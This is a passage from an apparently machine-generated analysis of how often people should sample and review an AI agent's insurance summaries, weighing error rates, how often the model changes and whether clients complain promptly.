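Lijo thinks people should stop checking when errors are rarer than the threshold. This follows from the all-or-none rule and is correct for an agent whose error rate is known and stable. At an error rate of 0.1%, reading all of the insurer's summaries would waste 18 hours a day. Full review would be worthwhile only if the average uncaught error led to more than 6,000 lost minutes.

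The case for a floor of review rests on the possibility of change. With *L* at 600 minutes and *c* at 5.7, the best sampling fractions are:

| Time between changes, at 200 summaries a day | No escapes lead to prompt complaints | 2% do | 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 working days | 23% | 21% | 14% |
| 100 working days | 7.2% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 1,000 working days | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0% |

The insurer is right to stop reviewing altogether if at least one in 14 escaped errors leads to a prompt complaint and changes come at least 100 working days apart. If only one in 50 does, changes have to be more than about 1,300 working days apart, or roughly five years. Few teams could expect that from an agent whose vendor replaces the model several times a year, although many replacements will do no harm.

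Complaints are a reasonable substitute for review when a mistake is obvious to the person who receives it, such as a broken web page. They work poorly for mistakes like a wrong notice period, which a client may not discover for a year. Almost none of these mistakes lead to a prompt complaint, so some review stays worthwhile however rarely the agent changes, though the best fraction of work to review may be well below 1%.

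A team that stops reviewing would also have to repeat the 299 clean reviews after every change. At the minimum of 11 reviews a day, the reviewer completes 299 in about 28 working days, so the small daily sample used to detect changes also keeps the evidence up to date.
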